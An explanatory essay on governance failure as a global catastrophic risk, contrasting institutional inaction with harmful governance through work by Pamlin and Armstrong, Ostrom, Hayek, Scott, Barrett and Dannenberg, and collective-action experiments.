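# Governance failure as a catastrophic risk: institutions that fail to act and institutions that make things worse

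## What governance failure means, and the two forms it takes

In the study of catastrophic risk, governance failure refers to the harm that results when the institutions responsible for common problems handle them badly. It takes two forms. In an inaction failure, an institution that could reduce a serious harm does nothing or far too little, as when a government ignores a famine it could relieve. In harmful governance, an institution's actions leave people worse off than if it had not acted. For example, a government might cause a famine by seizing farmers' grain.

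Governance is a wider notion than government. In *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995), the Commission on Global Governance, an international group of public figures, defined it as all the ways in which "individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs". The commissioners' examples range from a neighbourhood co-operative that maintains a water pipe to a stock exchange that regulates itself under government oversight. At the global level, they included campaign groups, multinational companies and the capital market alongside states. They wrote that none of this implies a world government. They wanted any adequate system to command the resources it needs and to "avoid overreaching", which is a fair early statement of the dangers of failing to act and of making things worse. Koenig-Archibugi (2019) finds early uses of "global governance" in the 1970s and credits its spread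 around 1990 mainly to former members of the World Commission on Environment and Development.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The term has no sharp boundary, though some researchers set a threshold. Gizmodo reported that in 2016 the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group, listed catastrophes that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. An existential risk is, more narrowly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the concept this way in 2002. A tyranny could cause such a loss of potential while leaving most people alive, but it would have to last. Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" for a condition in which nobody, inside or outside, can any longer change a political order or a set of values.

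### Bad governance as one of twelve risks

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, lists bad governance alongside nuclear war and asteroid impacts. The report covers risks with "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and does not recover. It includes a risk if the published literature gives some reason to expect an impact of that size and if people could do something about it. It classes eleven of the twelve risks as current, "exogenic" (roughly, natural) or emerging, and puts "future bad global governance" in a separate category, "global policy risk".

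Poor decisions can aggravate any of the twelve risks, so Pamlin and Armstrong reserved this entry for problems that arise "almost exclusively from bad policy choices". They split it into "failing to solve major solvable problems", such as failing to alleviate absolute poverty, and "actively causing worse outcomes", such as constructing a global totalitarian state. A totalitarian state seeks control over all of social life and permits no organised opposition.

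A problem is solvable in this sense if a remedy is known and affordable, so that only the decision or the cooperation is missing. Pamlin and Armstrong cited a World Bank comparison of successful poverty reduction in Brazil, China and India, and an Oxford analysis in which 18 of 22 countries had reduced poverty significantly. By their count, about two billion people were still poor, and they described poverty as a problem that current policies solve only in part. Inaction failures therefore come in degrees, and an institution can do a great deal of good while committing one. These failures can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious. The obstacle is often a collective action problem, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the standard case, in which each party gains by leaving the work to others, though all would gain if all did it.

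The executive summary of the same work describes the category more narrowly, as threats that arise when future governance "resorts to destructive policies" in response to the other challenges. That wording would exclude poverty. The chapter is the better guide because its diagram of governance disasters has a separate box for each of the two failures. The diagram also shows possible causes, including global instability and deliberate attempts to build a world dictatorship, and consequences ranging from enduring poverty to extinction.

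The most interesting of the diagram's twenty notes concern factors that could make governance better or worse. Nations must coordinate to build any system of global governance, good or bad. Smart sensors and mass surveillance could support new forms of government or large dictatorships. Safeguards are also difficult because most efforts to mitigate a disaster are themselves governance decisions, though the notes suggest that wider recognition of human rights might rule out some of the worst directions governance could take. The notes also point out that many value systems don't distinguish between action and inaction, so a world order that merely failed to encourage human flourishing would be almost as bad as one that blocked it, a conclusion many moral philosophers would dispute.

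### Why the risk has no probability

Pamlin and Armstrong gave rough probabilities for most of their risks over the next hundred years, but listed both figures for bad governance as "not available". They gave nuclear war a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold beyond which an infinite impact could follow, and a 0.005 per cent chance of causing the infinite impact itself. They even estimated "unknown consequences", meaning dangers that nobody has yet identified, at 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

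They gave two reasons why the estimate is hard. First, drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert judgement, they argued that long-range political forecasts are of doubtful validity and prone to strong biases, particularly when the forecaster's own values are at stake. Second, comparing the impact of continued poverty or global totalitarianism with that of billions of deaths requires a value judgement, which people make differently. They supposed that countries whose citizens put survival well above self-expression would be more willing to accept a dictatorship in exchange for fewer casualties.

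A dispute about values affects the estimate of probability as well as the estimate of impact. The figures in question are probabilities of crossing a threshold of badness, and we can't estimate the chance that an outcome will cross it without first deciding how bad the outcome is. Pamlin and Armstrong seem to have recognized this. The first of the five factors they list for estimating the probabilities is how to compare the severity of non-deadly policy failures with casualties, which no amount of data will settle.

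Their definitions create two further obstacles that they do not discuss. Mass poverty already exists, so the sensible question is how long it will last, not how likely it is to occur within a century. The second obstacle is that a stable world dictatorship might keep its population and industry intact. Humanity would then have suffered neither extinction nor collapse, so on a strict reading the outcome would not count as an infinite impact. Bostrom's definition would cover it because it includes lost potential.

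The lack of a numerical estimate does not mean the probability is low. The assessment says that a failed system of global governance would take "something extraordinary", because nations protect their sovereignty at almost any cost. But it also predicts that the probability will rise the longer the world puts off solving its other problems, since serious damage leaves less time for reflection and tends to polarise people. If this is right, the two failures are not independent, because years of inaction make harmful governance more likely.

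### How bad governance bears on the other risks

Pamlin and Armstrong went further, arguing that bad governance can worsen every other risk on the list and that every other risk worsens bad governance. The first half of this claim is easy to follow. Climate change gets worse when countries fail to coordinate, nuclear war becomes more likely when bad governance stokes conflict between nuclear powers, and a weak global response lets a failure in one economic or technical system spread to others. "Worsen" can mean making a disaster either more likely or more damaging. Governance can change the probability of a war, but with a super-volcano it can change only the damage, for example through food reserves or evacuation plans.

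The claim that the other risks in turn worsen governance has less support. The evidence cited for it is two reviews of psychological research on how groups decide, one of them about groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to silence doubts. This research deals with small groups, and concluding from it that states would govern worse after an asteroid strike is a considerable further step. One of the notes to the diagram gives a more political mechanism, that global instability can bring more pernicious systems of government to power and leave more problems unsolved. That is plausible for many disasters, though some have also prompted reform.

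Because the connection is so close, the risks are hard to count separately. A nuclear war that breaks out because diplomacy failed could be listed as a nuclear war and arguably also as a governance disaster, and anyone who added up the probabilities would count it twice. The Global Challenges Foundation's later lists avoid this problem by leaving bad governance out. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* names ten risks and covers governance in a separate part, "Governing the risk", with a chapter on how the world manages each one. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military uses of AI, and asteroids. In the closing essay, Eva Mineur and two colleagues describe weak governance as a condition that leaves humanity exposed in most of these areas, with asteroids as the contrasting case. They point out that states mount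 a coordinated response once an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth exceeds one per cent, while no comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation, a risk they consider far higher.

This is tidier, but it treats governance mainly as a response to other dangers. That leaves room for failures to act, but not for a world tyranny that grows out of politics alone. Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström write in the 2026 volume that governance can destabilise as well as stabilise, depending on how people exercise it, but the list of risks does not reflect this.

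### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

To treat governance as a condition that leaves people exposed is to treat it as a vulnerability, a weakness in a society that lets a hazard become a catastrophe. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, worked this idea out in detail. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Exposure is the number, scope and nature of the points where hazard and vulnerability meet. In the paper's example, an earthquake becomes a risk only if buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone and can fail under a shock of that size. The multiplication is schematic, since none of the terms has a unit, but unlike a list of hazards it reflects the fact that a society with grave weaknesses can succumb to a shock that a sturdier one would survive.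 The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses of this sort.

They then sorted vulnerabilities into four kinds by origin, and matched three of the four to concepts from law.

| Vulnerability | How it arises | Legal counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From human existence itself | None | Dependence on steady supplies of food, water and air |
| Passive | From lack of action | Omission | No warning system for super-volcanoes |
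| Active | From insufficient or misdirected action | Negligence | Bureaucratic interests that block coordination on a known risk |
| Intentional | Someone maintains it for a purpose | Intention | Nuclear missiles ready for launch on warning of an attack |

The passive and active kinds of failure do not correspond to inaction failure and harmful governance. Pamlin and Armstrong treat climate change as a problem awaiting a global solution, so failure to coordinate on it is a failure to act. Liu and colleagues class the same failure as active. They keep the passive label for failures that limit what people know, such as unwillingness to fund research into unidentified dangers. Their distinction depends on knowledge, since an institution that understands a risk and still does too little is more like a negligent party than an absent one. Enduring poverty would probably also count as active by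 that test, because its remedies are known.

This makes some sense. A ministry that knows about a flood risk and lets the dyke decay has usually been active in other ways, such as setting budgets and issuing building permits, so "inaction" describes only the missing repair. But the boundary is hard to apply consistently. Liu and colleagues admit that the line is thin and suggest recklessness as a possible mark of the active kind. Yet their table places a lack of global coordination on "identifying and addressing existential risks" under omission, next to the blocked coordination that they place under negligence.

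Launch-on-warning shows a different mismatch. The United States concentrates the authority to launch nuclear weapons and stands ready to fire them based on early-warning systems that can err. This raises the chance of an accidental war, and according to Liu and colleagues the vulnerability is intentional, because a deterrent with no chance of going off would deter nobody. The policy is harmful governance if the risk of accident adds more harm than deterrence has prevented, but the typology does not measure that. Its four kinds classify a weakness by how it came about, while the two-way division classifies an institution's conduct by its results. The two-way division is more useful for a tyranny, which is itself the bad result.

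Liu and colleagues do discuss harmful governance separately, using the medical term iatrogenesis, which means harm caused by the healer. An attempt to remove one vulnerability may create a worse one. They mention AI-assisted surveillance, which could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic but could also give a totalitarian regime accurate information for repression.

### Three baselines

An outcome is worse only in comparison with another outcome, the baseline. Judging an institution requires comparing three outcomes: what would have happened without it, what happened under its actual policy, and what would have happened under the best feasible policy. N, A and B are the numbers of deaths in these three cases, in that order.

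The following figures are invented for illustration. A disease would kill 100,000 people if there were no health agency (N) and 20,000 under the best feasible policy (B). Suppose that 70,000 die under the agency's actual policy (A). The agency has saved 30,000 people compared with its absence. It has also forgone 50,000 lives that it could have saved, and that is an inaction failure, however grateful the 30,000 may be. Now suppose instead that 120,000 die. The agency has forgone all 80,000 savable lives and has added 20,000 deaths that would not have occurred without it. The added deaths make this harmful governance. In general:

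Lives forgone = the smaller of A and N, minus B

Deaths added = A minus N, or zero if A is below N

The two quantities always sum to A − B, the difference between what happened and the best that could have happened. That total is 50,000 needless deaths in the first case and 100,000 in the second, but it doesn't show that the second agency did worse than no agency at all. Comparing the outcome only with N makes the first agency look good and leaves out the 50,000 needless deaths.

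In real cases, N and B are both estimates of things that never happened. Without the agency, hospitals, charities, companies and neighbours would still provide some governance, so N rests on a guess about how well they would do. B depends on what "feasible" means. Many agencies will look respectable if it covers only the knowledge and money available at the time, but almost none will if it includes what people learned afterwards. Poverty and tyranny are also difficult to measure because much of their harm is not death, and there is no agreed unit for comparing it with deaths.

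Totals can also hide harm. Suppose the agency with 70,000 deaths saved 40,000 people through quarantine and killed 10,000 with a contaminated vaccine. The net figures are the same as before, 30,000 saved and 50,000 forgone, so the formula shows no added deaths despite the 10,000 vaccine deaths. An honest assessment has to report those deaths separately from the net result.

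## The case that inaction is the greater danger

Writers who consider inaction the greater danger accept that governments can do harm, but they think most avoidable loss occurs because institutions fail to provide remedies that they could have provided. In the health agency example, they expect the agency to fail to prevent far more deaths than it causes.

As evidence for this view, the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report says that countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global targets they have agreed on for the environment and sustainable development. The foundation blamed a lack of collective will rather than a lack of knowledge or policies, which would mean that most of these problems are solvable. The count is crude, because it gives trivial and vital targets the same weight, and a country that misses an ambitious target may still have achieved a good deal.

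*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) looks at treaties and agencies instead of targets. They found clusters of rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, pandemics and climate change, mostly with weak enforcement. On other dangers, such as super-volcanoes and attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, they found mostly gaps in policy. No central body is responsible for foreseeing global catastrophic risks or has the power to coordinate responses to them.

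In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known argument that low spending shows neglect of catastrophic risks. He noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. He also judged that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on keeping its own technologies from destroying it. A treaty's budget is a narrow measure, since governments spend far more on vaccines and disease surveillance, some of which would help against an engineered pandemic. A small budget is also evidence of neglect only if more money would buy more safety, which seems a fair assumption for a treaty that has no inspectors.

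These facts show that inaction is common, but the case also depends on its continuing, which they don't show. If neglect came from ignorance, decades of scientific reports on the climate would have ended it. Another explanation, given in an article in The Conversation updated after the 2022 COP27 climate summit, is that liberal democracy has no agreed idea of the common good and treats scientific advice as one opinion among many. That can't be the whole explanation, because authoritarian states have let their emissions grow too. A better one has to start from incentives that almost any government faces.

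### Why states leave the work to others

A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Suppose that each of 100 equal states can spend 1 to create a benefit of 10 that all 100 share equally. A state that spends 1 gets back 10/100, or 0.1, from its own spending and ends up 0.9 worse off, so no state spends. If all of them spent 1, each would receive 100 × 0.1 = 10 and gain 9.

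More generally, let c be the cost of a unit of effort, b the benefit that each state draws from it, and N the number of states. The trap exists whenever

b < c < N × b

When the burden of acting outweighs the benefit to the state that acts, but not the combined benefit to all states, the collective action problem is what game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma. Each state does better by holding back, whatever the others do.

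Assuming equal states makes the result look bleaker than it is. A large power that received 15 per cent of the world's benefit would get back 1.5 for every 1 it spent, so it would pay without any treaty. Large states do supply some public goods for this reason, and smaller states benefit without paying. But even this power would turn down a project that cost 1 and brought the world 5, because its own share would be only 0.75.

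Ord extended the argument to future generations. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing human extinction have not been born, so they cannot vote or pay for it. A world government would remove the problem of sharing costs between countries, but not between generations. If living people received a hundredth of the benefit, for example, a world government that answered only to them would still neglect worthwhile projects.

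### Whose effort counts

The arithmetic above applies only to public goods for which one state's effort can substitute for another's. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The world gets 16 if the good depends on the sum of efforts, 2 if it depends on the weakest effort, and 9 if it depends on the best.

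The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total cut across all countries, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Each country's cut is a small part of that total, so the temptation to leave the work to others is strongest here.

Eradicating an infectious disease such as smallpox depends on the weakest national effort, because one country that still harbours the disease can reinfect the rest. This makes cooperation easier, since a country that has cleared the disease at home gains from eliminating it abroad, and so may pay for a poorer neighbour's vaccination campaign. When eradication fails, the usual obstacles are poverty, war or distrust in the last few places where the disease persists.

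Only one space agency needs to push an asteroid off course for everybody to be safe, and a second mission adds only insurance. NASA tested the technique in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about 33 minutes. The warning system had its first real test in January 2025, as the Global Challenges Foundation recounts, when astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3 per cent. That was above the agreed threshold, so a United Nations office notified every member state, and an advisory group of space agencies reviewed the data and decided that it was too early to plan a mission. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent and fell to 0.004 per cent by late February.

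Nobody had to pay for a deflection, so the episode tested little besides the sharing of information. Still, although Rhodes and Kemp describe the governance of asteroid impacts as minimal, they rate its coverage of detection and early warning as reasonably good. They worry mainly about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. Minimal institutions can be enough where one capable state has reason to act alone. The case for fearing inaction is therefore much stronger for dangers like climate change than for dangers like asteroids, and counting missing treaties is a poor way to tell where the danger lies.

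### What voters reward

A government might still neglect a danger that threatened only its own country. Prevention costs money now, but its benefits come later, possibly under another administration. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters make this neglect worse. They compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood control. Their model allowed for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

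Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but preparedness spending had, on average, no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

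They suggested several reasons for the pattern. Relief often comes as a payment to a household, whereas a flood barrier protects a whole district. Relief also makes the news, and voters can easily tell that the president provided it. They also pointed to the problem of baselines, since voters cannot see the damage a barrier prevented, and the better a preventive measure works, the less damage there is to see.

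Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that votes don't reliably show what voters want. Healy and Malhotra had measured only what voters rewarded, so Gilens and colleagues asked people about their preferences directly, surveying about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and running a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. A majority wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Because people can say this in a survey without having to pay the taxes, the researchers also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed as often as other measures.

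The paper's explanation is that prevention spending fails to win votes because people seldom hear about it. The paper cites earlier research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who act on that belief will do little about prevention and publicise even less of it.

The two studies are compatible, because voters can favour prevention in general and still fail to notice when a particular president pays for it. Politicians face the same incentive whether voters don't value prevention or don't notice it, so Healy and Malhotra's finding still supports the case. But the claim that democracies neglect prevention because their citizens are short-sighted looks much weaker, and publicity becomes a plausible remedy. Both studies also concern disasters that voters know well, so they don't show how people would vote on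 a danger that has never occurred.

### Vetoes and ageing rules

Even governments that want to act together must do so through institutions, many of which let a single member stop the rest. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Bridging the Governance Gap*, trace the weakness of the United Nations to its founding in 1945, when its designers limited its powers so that both Stalin and the United States Senate would accept it. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's decisions and block reform of the United Nations, including repeal of the veto.

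Unanimity can be unlikely even when each member will probably agree. If each of five veto-holders has a 0.8 probability of accepting a measure, and they decide independently, the probability that all five accept it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten veto-holders, it is about 0.11. In practice, allies tend to vote together and rivals apart, and rivalry can lower the probability further. During the Syrian civil war, both government and opposition forces used chemical weapons repeatedly. The Global Challenges Foundation attributes the lack of timely investigation and punishment partly to years of deadlock among the UN Security Council's permanent members.

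When reform is blocked, treaties also gradually become outdated, because they reflect their drafters' understanding of problems that keep changing. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff use the term "governance gap" for the resulting inability to deal with global problems through institutions built for a different world. In the foundation's report, Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo similarly argues that temperature targets and carbon budgets suit gradual, reversible change. An ice sheet that has passed its tipping point, beyond which its loss sustains itself, will not recover just because a country later returns to its carbon budget. The rules on biological weapons have a similar weakness, since they rely on national enforcement and slow diplomacy while the relevant tools and skills spread quickly.

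Article 109 of the United Nations Charter provides for a conference to review the Charter, though all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify any changes. Lopez-Claros and John Miller called for such a conference in a January 2026 article for the Global Governance Forum. They also asserted that the present system's shortcomings cause millions of deaths every year, but gave no calculation. Any total would depend on what counts as a feasible alternative.

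The veto is hard to judge for the same reason. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff doubt that the Senate would have ratified anything stronger in 1945. If so, the realistic alternative to a Council with vetoes was no Council. They also credit the United Nations system with real progress in health, transport, telecommunications and science, and think it has lagged mainly in collective security, disarmament, finance and the environment. The great powers have the most to lose from a binding rule in at least the first two of these areas.

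### Two experiments on averting a shared loss

Nobody can rerun a real negotiation with one cause removed, but researchers can do this with laboratory games. Manfred Milinski and colleagues reported an influential one in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever money they had left. If it had not, everyone in the group lost their remaining money with a probability of 90 per cent in ten of the groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the rest.

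| Probability of loss if the group misses the target | Groups that reached the target | Expected return for a player who pays nothing, if the group misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50 per cent | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10 per cent | 0 of 10 | €36 |

An equal share of the target was €20, so a player in a successful group that split the cost evenly kept €20. We should read the results in light of the table's last column. At 10 per cent, a group that paid nothing could expect to do better than one that met the target, so missing the target was not a failure to cooperate. At 50 per cent, the two could expect to do equally well. Every player clearly stood to gain from success only at 90 per cent, and half the groups still failed there, though narrowly.

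The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

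In the basic version, the danger threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player, which cost each player €6. A player who expected the others to buy their 15 had good reason to do the same, because buying none would save €6 but trigger a €15 loss. This makes it a coordination problem, which the players can solve just by talking.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each chip beyond the hundredth therefore lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment added, a €1 chip returned €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, with b = 0.2, c = 1 and N × b = 2. Buying all 200 chips was best for the group, but each player was better off leaving the expensive ones to others.

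| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Of the 20 groups that were uncertain about the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of safety, and the other four left the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent or more. These 20 groups talked more ambitiously than the groups that knew the threshold. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average player pledged 15.8 chips but bought fewer than eight. Still, most players bought some chips, although the theory predicted that nobody would buy any.

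Later work has refined this result. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the threshold but fails once the uncertainty is large enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) found that groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so warnings about tipping points may do some good even though nobody can say when those points will be reached. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which messages about mood and prospects kept cooperative players contributing when their group fell behind, but did not change the behavior of determined free riders.

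### From students to states

The success rates of groups of ten students playing for about €30 do not carry over to governments, so they do not imply that states have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe if scientists can locate the threshold. The comparison between groups is more useful. Barrett and Dannenberg drew the players from the same population, gave them the same money and changed one fact, and the number of groups that avoided catastrophe fell from 18 of 20 to none of 20. A difference that large gives some reason to think that the same fact matters outside the experiment.

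States should find it easier to cooperate than the Magdeburg students did in some respects, because they meet repeatedly, trade with each other and can punish a defector, none of which the students could do. Other differences should make cooperation harder. A student who refused to pay risked losing money within the hour, whereas a minister who refuses to cut emissions will have left office long before the worst damage, much of which will fall on other countries. The small size of the experiment's groups matters less than it seems, since the ten largest emitters produce roughly two-thirds of the world's greenhouse gases. The experiment's omission of inequality between countries is more serious, because a rich country and a poor one will disagree about what a fair share is before they discuss any threshold.

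Barrett and Dannenberg compared their results with the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments recognised a 2°C limit on warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. This resembles what happened in the groups with an uncertain threshold, but simpler explanations, such as opposition from domestic industries, also fit. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence for Barrett and Dannenberg's mechanism.

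Barrett and Dannenberg are more persuasive when they conclude that negotiators should change countries' incentives if scientists cannot remove the uncertainty. A treaty can restrict trade with countries that stay outside, as the ozone treaty did, so that joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined. A technical standard can have the same effect if it becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, and Barrett and Dannenberg credit one such standard with limiting the oil that tankers release at sea. These approaches don't need a world government, but they do need someone to design the treaty and a group of states large enough to make exclusion costly.

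### Cooperation without a central authority

Some who fear inaction go further and argue that only a central authority can overcome it. The classic statement of this view is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In Hardin's example, herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another animal, and together they ruin the grass. He concluded that the state must coerce the herders or the pasture must become private property.

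The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how herders, farmers and fishers manage shared resources in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had done so for centuries under rules of their own. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the common alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because a villager's hay was easy to check. Farmers around Valencia in Spain took turns using irrigation water in dry years and ran their own courts to settle disputes.

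Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, and looked for what separated them from the successes. The lasting arrangements had clear boundaries, and the people bound by the rules had a say in making them. Users monitored each other or paid someone to do it, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Outside governments at least tolerated the arrangement. In laboratory experiments she published with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992, players overused a shared resource far less when they could talk and choose their own system of fines.

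This evidence refutes the claim that only a central authority can help, but it barely weakens the wider case against inaction, because the villagers of Törbel governed their pasture with rules, monitors and fines. Where fishers failed to set up anything similar, the stock suffered much as Hardin would have predicted.

It is harder to say how far the lesson extends to the whole planet. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom and four colleagues, lists reasons for caution. States are more numerous and more varied than the users of a pasture, and they usually cannot bind each other without unanimous consent. A village that gets its rules wrong can copy its neighbour's, but there is only one planet to experiment on. The atmosphere also lacks the clear boundaries of a successful commons, since nobody can shut a polluter out of it.

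In a 2009 paper on climate change for the World Bank, Ostrom nevertheless argued against waiting for a single global treaty. Cities, regions and companies can begin at once, partly because cutting emissions often brings local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. A state that spends 1 and gets back 0.1 from a safer climate will still spend it if cleaner air at home is worth another 1.2. But food reserves for a volcanic winter bring a city few benefits in ordinary years, and research into unidentified dangers brings almost none. Ostrom's approach is therefore least promising for these kinds of protection, which by Ord's account also receive the least funding.

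## The case that harmful governance is the greater danger

The villagers Elinor Ostrom studied could see what their rules did to the pasture, and they could change a rule that didn't work. A ministry governing millions of people from a distant capital has neither advantage. The people most afraid of powerful institutions expect them to make many mistakes, but worry most about conditions in which nobody can correct a mistake or remove the people who made it.

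### How ordinary policies do harm

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can never assemble all the knowledge that a plan requires. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A planning office that works from statistics loses this knowledge, because statisticians have to group together items that differ in location or quality. Prices solve part of the problem. When a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users buy less, though hardly any of them have heard of the mine. An official who replaced the price with quotas would first have to find out which of thousands of users could most easily manage with less.

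Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, so his argument has less force where a decision depends mainly on science. A climate ministry can learn how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does without studying individual factories, but it can't learn the cheapest way for each factory to emit less. That is a reason for the government to act by taxing emissions and letting owners choose how to reduce them.

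James C. Scott, a political scientist, took the argument beyond economics in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials work from simplified descriptions of a society and have the power to make the society fit those descriptions. In his best-known example, German foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted spruce in rows that were easy to count and fell. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew badly because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil fertile.

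Information also gets lost inside institutions, a problem the economist Bryan Caplan discussed in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Under a dictator, a warning of disaster sounds like dissent, so subordinates keep quiet. Stalin, whom few dared to contradict, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Small distortions can also add up. Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain and officials at each of four levels add 10 per cent to the figure before passing it on. The figure that reaches the capital is 146 tonnes. If the government takes 40 per cent of the reported harvest, it takes 59 tonnes and leaves the farmers with 41 instead of 60. Exaggerated harvest reports contributed to the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

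Regulators may come to serve the firms they regulate, a process economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The cause is a collective action problem among the public. Suppose a rule adds $10 a year to the bills of 10 million customers and gives five firms $20 million each. Every firm will gladly pay for lobbyists, but hardly any customer will give up an afternoon to oppose them. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what fares they could charge, and it admitted no new major airline in the forty years from 1938.

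People also adapt to rules, sometimes in ways that defeat them. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which saved officials from measuring the houses. Peasants then built with as few windows as possible, and according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a set of notes on Scott's book, this damaged rural health for more than a century. From 1989, Mexico City barred each car from its roads on one weekday each week. The economist Lucas Davis found no improvement in air quality and some evidence that residents had bought extra cars. Protection against catastrophe can fail in the same way. A government that destroys infected poultry without compensating farmers gives them a reason to hide sick birds.

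### What lets an error grow

Mistakes like these occur in every country, and most cause modest waste or injustice. The harm depends largely on how long a mistake lasts. A policy that causes 10,000 deaths a year kills 20,000 people if voters end it after two years, and 300,000 if a dictator keeps it in place for thirty.

In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott attributed the worst planning disasters to the combination of rulers who believed they could redesign society on scientific lines, unrestrained state power, and a society too weak to resist. He considered working representative institutions by far the most important barrier to such disasters, and drew a parallel with Amartya Sen's explanation of why open societies have prevented famines. In Sen's account, rulers do not go hungry themselves, but they act in time if newspapers report the hunger and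 voters can remove them.

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that this sort of list treats the authoritarian state as one cause among several, when it is the one that does the damage and scientific planning is blamed by association. Some of Scott's own remarks support the objection. He acknowledged that everyone now benefits from some grand schemes of the past, and that nineteenth-century doctors who could have saved millions of lives often met popular prejudice and entrenched interests. His evidence is therefore strong against planning by rulers whom nobody can stop, but only moderate against planning in general.

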